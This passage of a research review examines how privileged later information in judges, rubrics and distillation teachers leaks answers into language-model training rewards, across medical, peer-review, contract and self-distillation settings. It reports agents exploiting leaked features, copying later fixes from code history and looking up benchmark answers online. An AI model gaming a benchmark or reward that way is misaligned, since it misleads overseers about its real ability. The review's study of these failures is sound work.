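The original judge's completeness score rose in both training runs, so it did not reveal the 19.8%. Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the quality rating ended only 0.007 above that of the untrained model. The ratings also come from a language model rather than physicians.

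A controlled test shows more clearly why the choice of sample matters. A model answered trivia questions after a user stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded it for agreeing with the user. The model gave the wrong answer only 3.1% of the time. To label every answer that mattered, the researchers needed either about 450 envelope samples or more than 14,000 ordinary ones.

### Hospital decisions scored with hindsight

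Checking a note's claims against the conversation works because the conversation contains what the note should say, but a decision about what to do next has no such source to check against. Whether a patient is ready to leave intensive care, for example, depends partly on how the patient fares afterwards, which is a good reason to use the later record when computing the reward.

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, built a reward of this kind from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital admissions.

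1. The researchers put the events of each admission in time order and cut the record at a random point, usually near the middle. They leave out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years.
2. They delete diagnosis codes from the part before the cut, so that the policy has to work out the diagnosis.
3. Qwen3-32B reads both parts of the record and writes a question about diagnosis, treatment, procedures or how to handle uncertainty. Its instructions require a question that the past alone can answer, and a reference answer that at least one later event confirms.
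4. The same model writes a rubric from the past, the future, the question and the reference answer. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the instructions forbid any mention of the future.
5. The policy receives the past and the question, and writes a group of answers.
6. Qwen3-32B marks each criterion as met or not met. Its prompt contains the past, the reference answer and the later events that confirm it. The reward is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points, limited to between 0 and 1.

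The policy never receives the later record, the reference answer or the rubric. The judge gives it a single score, which Nagar and colleagues call a "past-safe projection" of the judge's knowledge. This stops the policy from reading the later record directly, but the score alone is enough to leak answer information.

The main safeguard is the requirement in step 3 that the question be answerable from the earlier record. This is only an instruction, given to a model that has already read the later record. The method never checks whether a model without the later record can answer the question.

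Four physicians reviewed the material. They rejected none of the questions in 230 cases, called one question irrelevant in 1,000 comparisons between answers, and judged 89% of the rubric criteria suitable. But a sensible question can still have an answer that depends on the treating team's preferences. For example, two antibiotics may treat an infection equally well, and the record will contain the one the team happened to prescribe.

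### Where the improvement came from

The headline result is that an 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 on new patients. The table shows the scores on the study's own test.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 75.28% |
| Qwen3-8B after supervised training on the reference answers | 52.36% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 77.95% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO and merging | 84.91% |
| GPT-5 | 77.83% |

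Training with the hindsight reward added 2.67 points, which put the model level with GPT-5. Merging added another 6.96 points, or 72% of the total gain. The researchers merged the models by keeping roughly the largest 15% of the changes GRPO had made to the weights and adding them to the original model. Those changes came from the hindsight reward, but merging itself uses no patient records, so the headline score is weak evidence of how much the future record helped.

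MedGemma-4B showed a different pattern. GRPO raised its score from 27.01% to 63.40%, and merging left it almost unchanged. Much of that rise may come from learning the required answer format, since supervised training alone raised its score to 52.89%.

The test uses new patients, but Qwen3-32B writes the questions and rubrics and marks the answers, as it does in training. Its verdicts on single criteria matched the physicians' 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. A policy trained on these verdicts could learn the judge's preferences as well as better medicine.

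One likely preference is for longer answers. The merged model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, against 3,000 for GPT-5, and its largest advantage, 21 points, was in completeness. In blind comparisons with GPT-5, orthopaedic surgeons preferred the merged model's answers 86% of the time, and family doctors preferred them 48% of the time. The surgeons liked exhaustive answers, but the family doctors wanted the main answer first and objected to long lists of tests.

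Results on outside benchmarks suggest that some of the improvement is real. The merged model scored 0.415 on HealthBench, up from 0.364. It also gained between 1 and 5 points on four other medical tests, but each had only 200 questions, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

### Treating the care given as correct

The reward treats what the team did as the right answer, so a model gets the same credit for matching local custom as for matching good medicine. The merged model beat GPT-5 by 8.0 points on procedures and 7.6 on uncertainty, but by only 2.7 on diagnosis. Nagar and colleagues explain that answers about procedures and uncertainty depend most directly on what the team did next.

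That is consistent with better clinical judgment, but also with a policy that has learned one hospital's habits. MIMIC-IV comes from a single centre, and Yue and Vance's experiments suggest that habits of this general kind carry over to new cases. A test on another hospital's admissions would help distinguish the two explanations.

Leaving out patients who died or were readmitted is meant to keep bad care out of the references, but it also hides risk. Suppose doctors postpone surgery for 100 similar patients and 20 of them die. The rule removes those 20, and the remaining 80 records are all of patients who waited and did well. The rubrics would then favour waiting, even if earlier surgery would have saved more lives. The policy would also get less practice with the sickest patients, for whom a wrong decision matters most.

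The physicians also commented that the model's answer included wrong patient information in 16 of the family doctors' cases, and that some answers inferred a heart attack too readily and recommended aggressive treatment. Nagar and colleagues suggest adding a reward that ties clinical findings to the patient's past record. The combined reward would score the decision against the later outcome and the facts behind it against the past record, which seems the right way to divide the scoring.

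### When the judge reads the next passage

In MedUPS, Ben Shoham and colleagues use the later record more directly, by having the judge compare each answer with the next passage of the case report. The judge also scores how well the visible part of the case supports each answer, whereas CLR-voyance's rubrics include this criterion only if Qwen3-32B writes it.

MedUPS also has a filter that may remove some unfair questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote each question so that the next passage would answer it, then answered the question itself. A judge kept the question only if that answer matched the report, which left 21,874 of 46,447 candidates (47%). If DeepSeek-R1 saw only the visible case when answering, as the description suggests, the filter discards many decisions that a capable model could not predict. That moves the reward closer to an answer key, although some of the remaining matches will be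 lucky guesses.

In both projects, information about later events also leaks into the policy's input, because the model that writes the questions has access to those events. In one MedUPS question, the policy must give the most likely diagnosis based on the patient's symptoms and "ingestion of rhododendron flowers". The answer is rhododendron poisoning, so the question already singles out the decisive clue. Similarly, if a question about leaving intensive care is written only because the patient later left, the policy can learn that the answer is usually yes.

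A doctor using the system would have to ask questions without knowing the outcome. The test questions come from the same process as the training questions, so the test scores cannot measure how much the policy relies on the questions' hints about the outcome. Questions written by someone who has read only the earlier part of the record would avoid this problem.

Training raised accuracy on the next step for all three models:

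| Model | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 57.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-3-8B | 37.8% | 44.4% |

DeepSeek-Chat supplied the reward and also graded the test, under a stricter rule that accepts only answers matching the report. That rule gives full credit to an unsupported guess that happens to match and none to a sound alternative, even though the cases are uncommon and several next steps may be reasonable. Unlike the forecasts in *Future-as-Label*, the answers don't include a probability, so a policy can't get credit for appropriate uncertainty. No clinician checked the verdicts.

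### Predictors recorded after the prediction

Later records can also leak in through the columns of a dataset. In LeakBench, Bao and colleagues had AI agents build models that predict deaths in hospital. The training and validation data both include columns with information recorded later, such as the length of the stay, so an agent can raise its validation score by using them. Agents running on DeepSeek and GPT models used these columns in every unconstrained run, but in a separate test an agent running on a Claude model avoided them with and without an explicit rule about time.

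On a synthetic task with known answers, a model that used late features scored 0.45 on AUPRC, which measures how well a model picks out the few patients who die. Without those features, the same procedure scored 0.27. AUROC, a more familiar measure of how often a patient who dies gets a higher predicted risk than one who survives, changed much less, so a ranking by AUROC could hide most of the problem.

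LeakBench detects late features by tracing where each one came from. If the prediction happens at time *t*, a feature *j* that becomes available at time *t<sub>j</sub>* gets the label

$$A_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_j\le t\\ 0 & \text{if } t_j>t\end{cases}$$

A feature computed from other columns takes the lowest label among them:

$$A_{\text{derived}}=\min_{j\in\text{sources}}A_j.$$

For example, a risk score that combines age with length of stay gets min(1, 0) = 0 for a prediction made on admission, because the length of stay isn't known yet. If the agent doesn't declare what a new feature is made from, the feature fails automatically. This rule matters because Bao and colleagues observed late information inside an undocumented "risk score". The checker then refits the model without the late features to measure how much they had inflated the model's score.

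The check does not use column names. When the researchers renamed or disguised the late columns, agents still chose them and the check still caught them, but a filter based on names failed.

CLR-voyance removes diagnosis codes by looking for the letters "ICD" in the name of an event's source. The admissions also include a table of emergency department diagnoses, which could pass this filter if its name lacks those letters. Similarly, a rubric criterion that depends on a later test result should count as late information, even if it doesn't mention the future.

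One agent, told exactly which features had failed, removed them, passed all six of LeakBench's checks and reached an AUPRC of 0.269, close to the 0.261 of a model that followed expert practice. Bao and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because the feedback came close to making the corrections for the agent. In another experiment, with a different model, the feedback stated only the rule about time, without naming any features. The agent corrected its choices in all three runs, but its AUPRC was lower, at 0.226.

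The check depends on having the correct date for each field. The researchers decided when each field becomes available, and independent clinicians have not yet confirmed those decisions. The check also depends on agents declaring their sources truthfully, although for agents that write code, the software can trace the sources from the code they run.

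## Review and contract tasks: decisions and final drafts in the judge's view

Peer review and contract negotiation leave long records in which later documents often respond to earlier ones. Authors run new experiments because a reviewer asked for them, and a supplier changes a clause because the customer's lawyer marked it up. A reward based on the final documents can therefore credit a first review or a first set of edits for matching something that did not exist when it was written.

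### What a reviewer has when writing

The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides peer review into submission, review, rebuttal, discussion, meta-review and final decision. The table shows what each stage adds at a typical machine-learning conference.

| Stage | New material | Does a first-round reviewer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The manuscript and its appendices | Yes |
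| Reviews | Other reviewers' comments and first scores | No |
| Rebuttal | The authors' replies, new experiments, sometimes a revised manuscript | No |
| Discussion | Revised scores | No |
| Meta-review and decision | A summary of the reviews, and the verdict | No |
| Final version | The corrected paper | No |

Three projects have used reinforcement learning to train reviewing models on such records. In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a full review with a rating. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained an agent to do the same job. It chooses which section to read next and logs claims, questions and evidence as it goes. The model in *ACTREVIEW* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower task. It receives a category of weakness, such as "insufficient experiments", and explains what is wrong with the paper and how to fix it.

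| | ReviewRL | ProReviewer | ActReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the paper the policy reads | Not stated | Initial submission | Not stated |
| Human material behind the reward | Average rating, plus reviews or meta-reviews | Average initial rating | Reviews and authors' rebuttals |
| What the judge decides | Which of two reviews is better | How deep and well grounded the review is | How well the output meets one criterion |
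| What the researchers kept out | ICLR 2025 papers, from training | Revised manuscripts and revised scores | Rebuttal text, from the policy's input |

None of these rewards includes the acceptance decision, which would be a crude target. Only 33.1% of the papers in ProReviewer's test set were accepted, so a model that always recommended rejection would match the decision about 67% of the time.

### Matching the scores to the manuscript

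ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, lets authors update their manuscripts during the rebuttal period. A developer who downloads papers and scores afterwards can easily pair a manuscript with scores given to a different version.

| Manuscript | Human material in the reward | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | First reviews and scores | Nothing, as far as timing goes |
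| Initial | Revised scores | The reward depends on experiments the policy cannot see |
| Revised | First reviews and scores | The policy earns reward for criticizing faults the authors have already fixed |
| Revised | Revised scores, first reviews | The scores fit the text, but the criticisms may not |

Suppose three reviewers give a submission 5, 5 and 6, an average of 5.33. The authors then add a missing experiment, and the scores rise to 6, 6 and 8, an average of 6.67. ReviewRL rewards a rating by its closeness to the human average:

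$$R_{\text{rating}}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-\hat s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *s* is the human average, *ŝ* is the policy's rating, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls off. With σ set to 1 for illustration, a policy that reads the initial manuscript and rates it 5.33 receives a reward of 1.00 against the first scores but only 0.41 against the revised ones. Over many papers, training on revised scores would teach the policy to predict the outcome of the discussion. This is partly reasonable, because a good reviewer can often tell which faults are easy to repair, but it is a different skill from judging the manuscript it was given.

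Fang and colleagues avoided the problem by matching each initial submission with its own reviews and initial scores. The average rating can therefore serve as the reference answer for what reviewers thought of that text. Zeng and colleagues do not state which manuscript version they used or whether their ratings predate the rebuttals. Anyone reusing their method would need to check both, though the omission isn't evidence of leakage. Keeping ICLR 2025 papers out of training guards only against contamination.

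The rank correlation between ReviewRL's ratings and the human averages on 472 ICLR 2025 papers rose from 0.34 after supervised training to 0.63 after reinforcement learning. The test does not compare scores from before and after the rebuttal, so it cannot show whether the policy was judging manuscripts or predicting final scores.

An early failure in that project fits the averaging argument. When Zeng and colleagues skipped supervised training, the policy rated nearly every paper about 6. Most human averages lie between 5 and 6, so a policy that cannot tell papers apart does best by guessing near the middle. They got a wider range of ratings by starting with supervised training and showing the policy fewer papers with middling ratings and more with extreme ones.

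The same clustering makes ProReviewer's rating results hard to interpret. Its rating reward falls in proportion to the distance between the agent's rating and the human average. The trained agent scored 0.88 out of 1, which means an average error of about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. A model that always answered 5 might score nearly as well, because the average rating in the test set was 5.3. The published comparison doesn't include such a baseline.

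A test with planted errors is more informative, because nothing that happened after submission can affect the right answer. Fang and colleagues used 115 papers into which earlier researchers had inserted logical errors, such as a conclusion that contradicts the paper's own results. ProReviewer's agent reported 27% of the errors, and the group's reimplementation of ReviewRL reported 17%. Both used the same base model and reward functions, so the difference probably comes from how ProReviewer's agent reads and keeps notes rather than from a better-informed reward.

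### Human reviews as opponents and as examples

The rating makes up half of ReviewRL's reward. For the other half, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reads the paper, the policy's review and a reference review, and picks the better review. The policy gets 1 if its review is picked and 0 if the reference is. The reference is either a model's summary of several human reviews or a meta-review from an existing dataset.

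The judge is instructed to assess accuracy, coverage, detail, comparison with earlier work, constructiveness and clarity, but not whether the policy's review agrees with the reference. The policy is therefore rewarded for writing a better review than the reference, and gains little by guessing its contents. This is safer than the comparison with a doctor's note, where every matching guess earned credit.

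Some risk remains if the reference draws on the rebuttal. If it praises an ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time) that the authors added after the first reviews, the judge might mark down a review that correctly complains about the missing ablation. Zeng and colleagues did not test for this. Building references only from first-round reviews and including the initial manuscript in the judge's prompt would rule out this problem.

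Adding the comparison to the reward seems to help. Another model, Llama 3.3, scored the trained model's analytical depth on a five-point scale. With the rating reward alone, the score was 3.96, about the same as the 3.99 before reinforcement learning. With the comparison added, it was 4.18.

Later information could also enter through the policy's own input. ReviewRL gives the policy passages from a search of the preprint server arXiv, and Zeng and colleagues describe no date limit on that search. The training papers go back to 2016, so a search made years later could return work that built on a submission or refuted it. The policy might then learn to rely on evidence that a reviewer of a new paper never has. Limiting the search to work available at the submission deadline would remove the risk.

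ProReviewer uses human reviews before reinforcement learning starts. A large teacher model received each paper with a human review and reconstructed the steps a careful reader might have taken to write that review. The reconstruction had to cover every point in the review. Human reviewers bring outside knowledge, for instance that another group published the same idea two years earlier, but the agent can read only the manuscript. Examples based on such points may teach the agent to assert things it has no way of finding.

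Fang and colleagues checked whether the trained agent's criticisms had support. Two people examined 120 points from its reviews and the 172 log entries they cited. The log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the cited entries were faithful to the paper. Common errors included misread tables and explanations the authors never gave. Most of the agent's statements therefore rest on the manuscript, but the check does not show where the unsupported ones came from.

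### Advice drawn from rebuttals

Reviewers often name a problem without proposing a remedy, while the authors' reply shows what they could actually do about it. Ma and colleagues used this to produce training data from 15,819 papers, in three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 splits the reviews into single criticisms and pairs each one with the part of the rebuttal that answers it, giving about 40,000 pairs.
2. GPT-5.4 rewrites each pair as a criticism and a revision plan, worded as though a first-round reviewer had written both.
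3. For the pairs set aside for reinforcement learning, GPT-5.4 writes a rubric from the rewritten version, the original criticism, passages from the paper, a second model-written answer and several attempts by the policy.

The policy never receives the rebuttal, and automatic filters remove revision plans that mention it. In an audit of 500 examples, 97.6% were free of such mentions. The audit looked at wording, so a plan can pass it and still recommend exactly the experiment that the authors later ran. A separate check even required the rebuttal to support the plan, and 86.4% of the examples passed.

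Information from the rebuttal therefore reaches the reward by design, and whether it works as an answer key depends on how predictable the remedy was. In one published example, a reviewer asks why a paper combines two training penalties. The rewritten plan asks the authors to test each penalty alone and then both together, which any competent reviewer could have suggested. But a criterion that required a particular private dataset, because the authors happened to have it, would reward guessing.

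The judge could not catch a bad guess of this kind. Its published scoring prompt contains the task type, one criterion and the policy's output, but not the paper. If an output cites a table that does not exist and the citation fits the criterion, the judge has no way to check whether the table is real.

Ma and colleagues also trained versions of the model with simpler rewards, the closest this literature comes to a controlled comparison. The table gives GPT-5.4's overall scores for the results.

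| Reward | Criticisms | Revision plans |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| One fixed rubric per task | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Judge with passages from the paper and no rubric | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Separate rubric for each criticism, based partly on the rebuttal | 69.3 | 73.4 |

Scores were 4.2 and 4.7 points higher with the separate rubrics than with the judge that saw no later material. But the rubrics also contained the original criticism and a list of the policy's typical mistakes, so the rebuttals may account for little of the gain. The same model, GPT-5.4, wrote the rubrics, gave the rewards and produced these scores.

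Better evidence comes from 175 test cases written by independent reviewers, who read 50 papers from 2025 and 2026 without seeing the original reviews or rebuttals. Each case describes a weakness and what would resolve it. Human raters gave the trained model's plans 1.70 out of 2 for resolving the problem, against 1.23 for GPT-5.1, and the two models scored almost equally on technical correctness. The advice the model learned from rebuttals therefore seems useful on new papers.

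In 17.1% of the same cases, the model presented one fix as necessary when others would have worked, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.1. The rate was 19.4% before reinforcement learning, so the supervised examples are a likelier cause than the reward, although one would also expect references with a single remedy per problem to encourage this habit.

The policy's own prompt also contains a hint. Every training prompt names a category of weakness that a real reviewer raised, so "no weakness" is never the right answer. But a user who wants a full review would have to try all 17 categories, most of which don't apply to a given paper. The MedUPS questions about patients had a similar flaw.

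Ma and colleagues tested this on 360 paper-category pairs in which the paper showed no weakness in that category. Their model invented a criticism in 21.7% of cases, and GPT-5.1 in 68.6%. At a rate of 21.7%, a paper with weaknesses in three of the 17 categories would receive about three unfounded criticisms across the other 14, as many as it has real weaknesses. This estimate is rough because the rate probably varies by category.

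### A later fix in the code's history

Coding tasks can expose the answer to the policy itself. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software projects. According to a 2025 account by NIST, the US standards agency, users of the benchmark discovered that some agents were finding the later state of the code in the project's version history. An agent that reviews code could also find the later fix there, which would show it which lines were wrong.

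Hiding the fix from the judge would not help here. Even if the judge checks the code properly, with tests that any correct fix would pass, the agent would still earn full reward for copying. On a new bug, there is no later fix to copy. Developers have to delete the later history before they give the agent the project, and watch other tools too. NIST also reports that Scale AI, an evaluation company, caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and that blocking one website that hosts many benchmarks lowered their performance by about 15%.

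### From first draft to signed contract

A contract negotiation has a similar timeline. A playbook is a client's standing instructions on which terms to ask for, which to accept and when to refuse. A redline is a copy of the contract with proposed changes marked.

| Stage | New material | Does the lawyer have it for the first redline? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | One side's proposed clauses, often from a template | Yes |
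| Playbook | Preferred terms, fallback positions and limits | Yes |
| First redline | The lawyer's changes | This is the output |
| Counterparty's reply | Changes accepted, rejected or altered | No |
| Later rounds | Concessions, often traded between clauses | No |
| Signed text | The agreed wording | No |

What counts as privileged information changes with each round of negotiation. The counterparty's reply to the first redline is privileged when the judge scores that redline, but it is an ordinary part of the input when the judge scores the second. The playbook is also privileged if only the judge has it.

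### What the contract judges see

In one system, the negotiated outcome reaches the reward through the reward model's training labels. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, developed with the New York utility Con Edison, that rewrites problematic contract clauses. The policy receives the clause, similar revisions from past contracts and related clauses from the current one. The reward model, a classifier, then takes the rewritten clause as input and estimates the probability that it is acceptable, which serves as the reward.

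Topollai and colleagues drew their labels from 24 hand-picked examples and 20 negotiated contracts with tracked edits. They labelled a clause unacceptable if negotiators had edited it, and acceptable if it differed from the template but carried no edits. An edit can mean that the clause was bad, or just that one side had more bargaining power. The labels don't distinguish these cases, so the classifier learns how often negotiators objected to similar wording. Its judgments are therefore noisy, but it leaks little answer information, because a policy can reasonably predict what people usually object to.

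The classifier was right on 84.7% of 430 real revisions, compared with 66.7% for calling every revision acceptable. The test was not fully independent, because Topollai and colleagues had used the labels of real revisions to filter the synthetic revisions they trained the classifier on. With one example in the prompt, reinforcement learning raised the share of successful rewrites from 59.1% to 80.8%. The same classifier supplied the reward and counted the successes, so this shows that the policy learned to satisfy the classifier, but not whether a counterparty would sign more of the clauses.

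The legal AI company Harvey used rubrics to judge a model's work during training. According to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, the training used about 1,750 tasks, each with a short request from a law firm partner, a closed set of client documents and an expert rubric averaging about 50 criteria. The reward combines the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, and adds a bonus for meeting every criterion. Harvey used no customer data.

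The closed set of documents is a good safeguard. If the experts wrote their criteria from the same files that the model receives, the rubric is an answer key. Harvey does not state whether the judge also reads those files. Without them, the judge could not recognize an invented fact that fits a criterion.

The bonus would increase the harm from any faulty criterion. With 50 criteria, each is worth about 2% of the marks for criteria met. But if one depended on a fact missing from the files, a lucky guess could earn the bonus when no honest answer could. Nothing suggests that this happened, and an expert could easily check by trying to meet every criterion from the files alone.

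Harvey's results for contracts are modest so far. On a held-out set of 50 contract tasks, the model met every criterion on one more task than before, a gain of 2 percentage points. It also did substantially better than its base version on Redline Bench, a test it had not been trained on. In that test, made by the company Crosby, models exchange redlines over several rounds and are graded against lawyers' rubrics.

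A source-grounded approach exists for legal questions, though not for negotiation. *Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning*, by Franzone, Noël and colleagues, trained judges on preferences about whether the retrieved material is sufficient to answer a question, and whether an answer is faithful, complete and legally correct. These judges beat general-purpose ones by up to 25.5 percentage points, particularly when the retrieved material was insufficient. A judge that detects insufficient material would also be desirable for contracts, where the right response to a missing figure may be to ask the client.

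There is very little controlled evidence on contracts. None of these three projects reports training the same model both with and without the signed text in the judge's view. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, but a constructed example can show its direction.

### A liability cap agreed later

Suppose a supplier sends a customer a draft services contract worth $1 million a year that limits the supplier's liability to $1 million. Under the customer's playbook, its lawyers must first ask for $2 million and insist that the limit does not apply to data breaches. After a month of bargaining, the supplier's insurer agrees to cover $1.75 million. The parties sign at that figure, with data breaches outside the limit.

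A policy that has the draft and the playbook writes three versions of the first redline. Two judges score each version, giving 5 points for the figure, 3 for excluding data breaches and 2 for clear drafting. One judge compares the figure with the signed text. The other has only the draft and the playbook, and checks whether the redline matches the playbook's opening position. The scores are invented for this example.

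| Version | Limit | Data breaches excluded? | Judge with signed text | Judge with draft and playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 million | Yes | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 |
| B | $1.75 million | No | 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |
| C | $1 million | Yes | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 |

The average score is 5.67 under both judges. When the judge is given the signed text, version B gets an advantage of +1.33, so training makes it more likely, even though it omits the protection the customer cares about most. Version A follows the instructions exactly but gets −0.67, the same as version C, which accepts the supplier's figure without objecting. When the judge is given only the draft and playbook, the advantages are +4.33 for A, −3.67 for B and −0.67 for C.

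A gentler scoring rule would only partly help. If the judge deducted 1.25 points for every $250,000 of difference from the signed figure, version A would score 8.75 and rank first. But a copy of A with its figure changed to $1.75 million would score 10, so training would still push the policy towards the signed figure.

Putting the signed figure in the first redline would be a mistake even if the policy could predict it perfectly. The customer reached $1.75 million after asking for $2 million. If its lawyers had opened at $1.75 million, the supplier would probably have bargained them below that. The signed figure is partly a result of the first redline, so it cannot be the correct content for that redline. By contrast, a blood pressure reading that the doctor never said aloud was at least true at the time of the visit.

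The judge with the playbook cannot assess whether a demand is realistic. If the playbook called for $50 million, a redline demanding that amount would get full marks even if it killed the deal. Only past negotiations can show what counterparties tend to accept. A reward model trained on many of them, like the one Topollai and colleagues built, can provide that information without giving the judge the figure from the contract it is scoring.

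## When the judge returns text or word-by-word guidance

A judge that has read the signed contract could score a first redline 7 out of 10, which reveals a little about the signed text. If it instead writes that the liability limit should have been $1.75 million, it reveals the exact figure.

A verdict of accept or reject can carry at most one bit of information, and a whole-number score from 0 to 10 can carry at most about 3.5 bits. A policy can recover a hidden fact from such scores only by trial and error over many attempts, but a written critique can include the fact itself. Guidance on every word can carry even more information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of such methods, describes a teacher that assigns a probability to each of about 150,000 possible tokens at every position in an answer. For an answer of 1,024 tokens, this is more than 150 million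 numbers, each of which can depend on *z*.

### The same model as teacher and student

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) produces this word-by-word guidance without a larger model. The same model acts as both student and teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is that it is given the answer.

1. The student receives the prompt *x* and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the prompt and the privileged information *z*, such as a worked solution. It writes nothing, but reads the student's attempt and gives the probability of every possible next token at each position.
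3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the prompt plus everything the student has written before position *t*. The student minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid h_t,z)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\right],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|\pi)=\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)},$$

where *q* is the teacher, π the student and *a* a possible next token. The divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> is zero when the two give the same probabilities.

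In a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the teacher receives feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from running the code or a judge's written assessment. If that assessment includes a hidden fact, the fact can affect the teacher's guidance on every word.

### Advice the student cannot follow

Suppose nobody says the blood pressure reading aloud, and among visits with similar transcripts, the doctor's note calls it "raised" in 80% of cases and "normal" in the rest. When the student reaches that word in its own note, a teacher that has read the doctor's note assigns 90% probability to the word the doctor used and 10% to the other.

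The student cannot tell the visits apart, so it does best by matching the teacher's average probability for "raised", which is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. It therefore learns to invent a reading, writing "raised" about three times in four. A reward for matching the doctor's note would also teach it to invent a reading, but it would write "raised" every time.

Even the best student still differs from the teacher on each visit. In general, with *q̄* for the average teacher,

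$$\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|\pi)\big]=\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\|\pi)\big]+I(a;z\mid h).$$

The last term is the conditional mutual information between the next word and the hidden answer, which measures how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the teacher's next word once *h* is known. It is 0.25 in the example, and no student that sees only *x* can reduce it, however large the model. If *z* added nothing to the teacher's predictions, the term would be zero.

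### Early gains and later decline

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) apply this result to self-distillation in *Self-Distilled RLVR* and explain how the gap could harm training. The part of the update that depends on the hidden answer averages to zero over all possible answers, but training handles one answer at a time, so these effects need not cancel. Early on, the student is far from the average teacher and learns mostly useful things. Once it gets close, the answer-specific part of the update dominates, and the student starts to link particular prompts to particular answers.

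Their experiments fit this account. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems with images, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while the model referred more and more often to a solution it had never received. In one output, it wrote that "the reference solution says" no, then expressed doubt about its own calculation. The difference between teacher and student shrank steadily when the teacher was a larger model without privileged information, but soon stopped shrinking under OPSD.

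Giving the student less information from the teacher did not reliably reduce leakage. When the student learned only from the teacher's single most likely word, it referred to the unseen solution more often than when it learned from the full set of probabilities. A single word can leak more than the full set if the answer determines which word the teacher ranks highest.

The mathematics proves that the gap exists, but not that performance must decline. The gap is constant, so it doesn't change the average update, and the harm depends on how the noise accumulates. Yang and colleagues also trained OPSD with ten times the learning rate of GRPO, following the original method's settings, which could have contributed to the decline. In their results, OPSD still averaged 52.5%, compared with 51.5% before training and 53.9% for GRPO, but *CEPO* (2026) reports that OPSD and SDPO both scored below the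 untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

### A perfect teacher with nothing to teach

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove in *PAST* that a teacher can succeed every time and still teach the student nothing. For example, suppose the task is to write ten identical binary digits, and the student picks each digit at random. The teacher can read the student's whole attempt, including digits after the position it is advising on. It recommends the student's last digit at every position, which always solves the task.

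The last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it, so the teacher's advice, averaged over attempts, is 50% for each digit at every position. The student already does this. Exact imitation therefore leaves it succeeding once in 512 attempts, although it could solve the task by always writing zeros.

A teacher's own success rate is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. Feng and colleagues show that, on average, the teacher's advice has to favour words that raise the student's chance of success when the student continues alone. So their method trains the teacher to find a successful continuation on failed attempts, while staying close to what the student would write, and to leave the student's behaviour unchanged on correct ones.

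A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.4% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 42.8% for OPSD and 40.5% for GRPO. The gain over OPSD had a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 8.3 points. The teacher had more privileged information than the OPSD teacher because it also received the student's complete attempt. Extra information can therefore help when the teacher learns to give advice the student can use.

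### Counting the claims that depend on a missing answer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, counted how often a student model asserted an unsupported answer and then built a derivation that treated the answer as known to be right. Across five sizes of Qwen3 model, OPSD training raised the count from 13 to 37 per 10,000 outputs, while average accuracy on mathematics competitions fell from 59.6% to 53.2%. The extra claims appeared in only about 0.24% of outputs, far too few to explain a six-point drop by themselves. They are probably a sign of a broader change in how the model reasons.

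To test the cause, Wu and colleagues kept the teacher the same but let the student read its whole attempt while predicting each word of it during training, so both had access to a complete answer. Late in training, this version made 45% fewer unsupported claims than OPSD and scored 6.2 points higher.

This supports the idea that unequal information causes the damage. But adding 6.2 points to OPSD's final score gives about 59.5%, almost exactly the model's score before training. The change seems to have prevented harm without teaching the model much, perhaps because it mostly trained predictions that the model never makes in real use. The full DAPD method combines several such comparisons with the original OPSD objective. On six benchmarks, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 54.5% to 57.3%, while OPSD reached 55.3%.

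*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* found no such increase when it tested its student without hints. The hints came from a stronger agent's successful runs, and each gave the agent's actions in full detail, only the names of the tools it used, or a written summary of the run. The lists of tool names led to the highest share of training outputs flagged by the keyword search. Each flagged word lowered the reward by 0.1 points, on a scale from −1 to 1, and this penalty made no noticeable difference to task performance.

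In the paper's main method, the teacher writes the training outputs with the hint in its input. Its mentions of the hint are therefore accurate, so these counts don't measure the same thing as counts of a student citing a solution it never saw. Both methods in the paper also keep the task's own reward in the objective, which may stop the student from copying advice that doesn't work without the hint.

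### What the teacher should read

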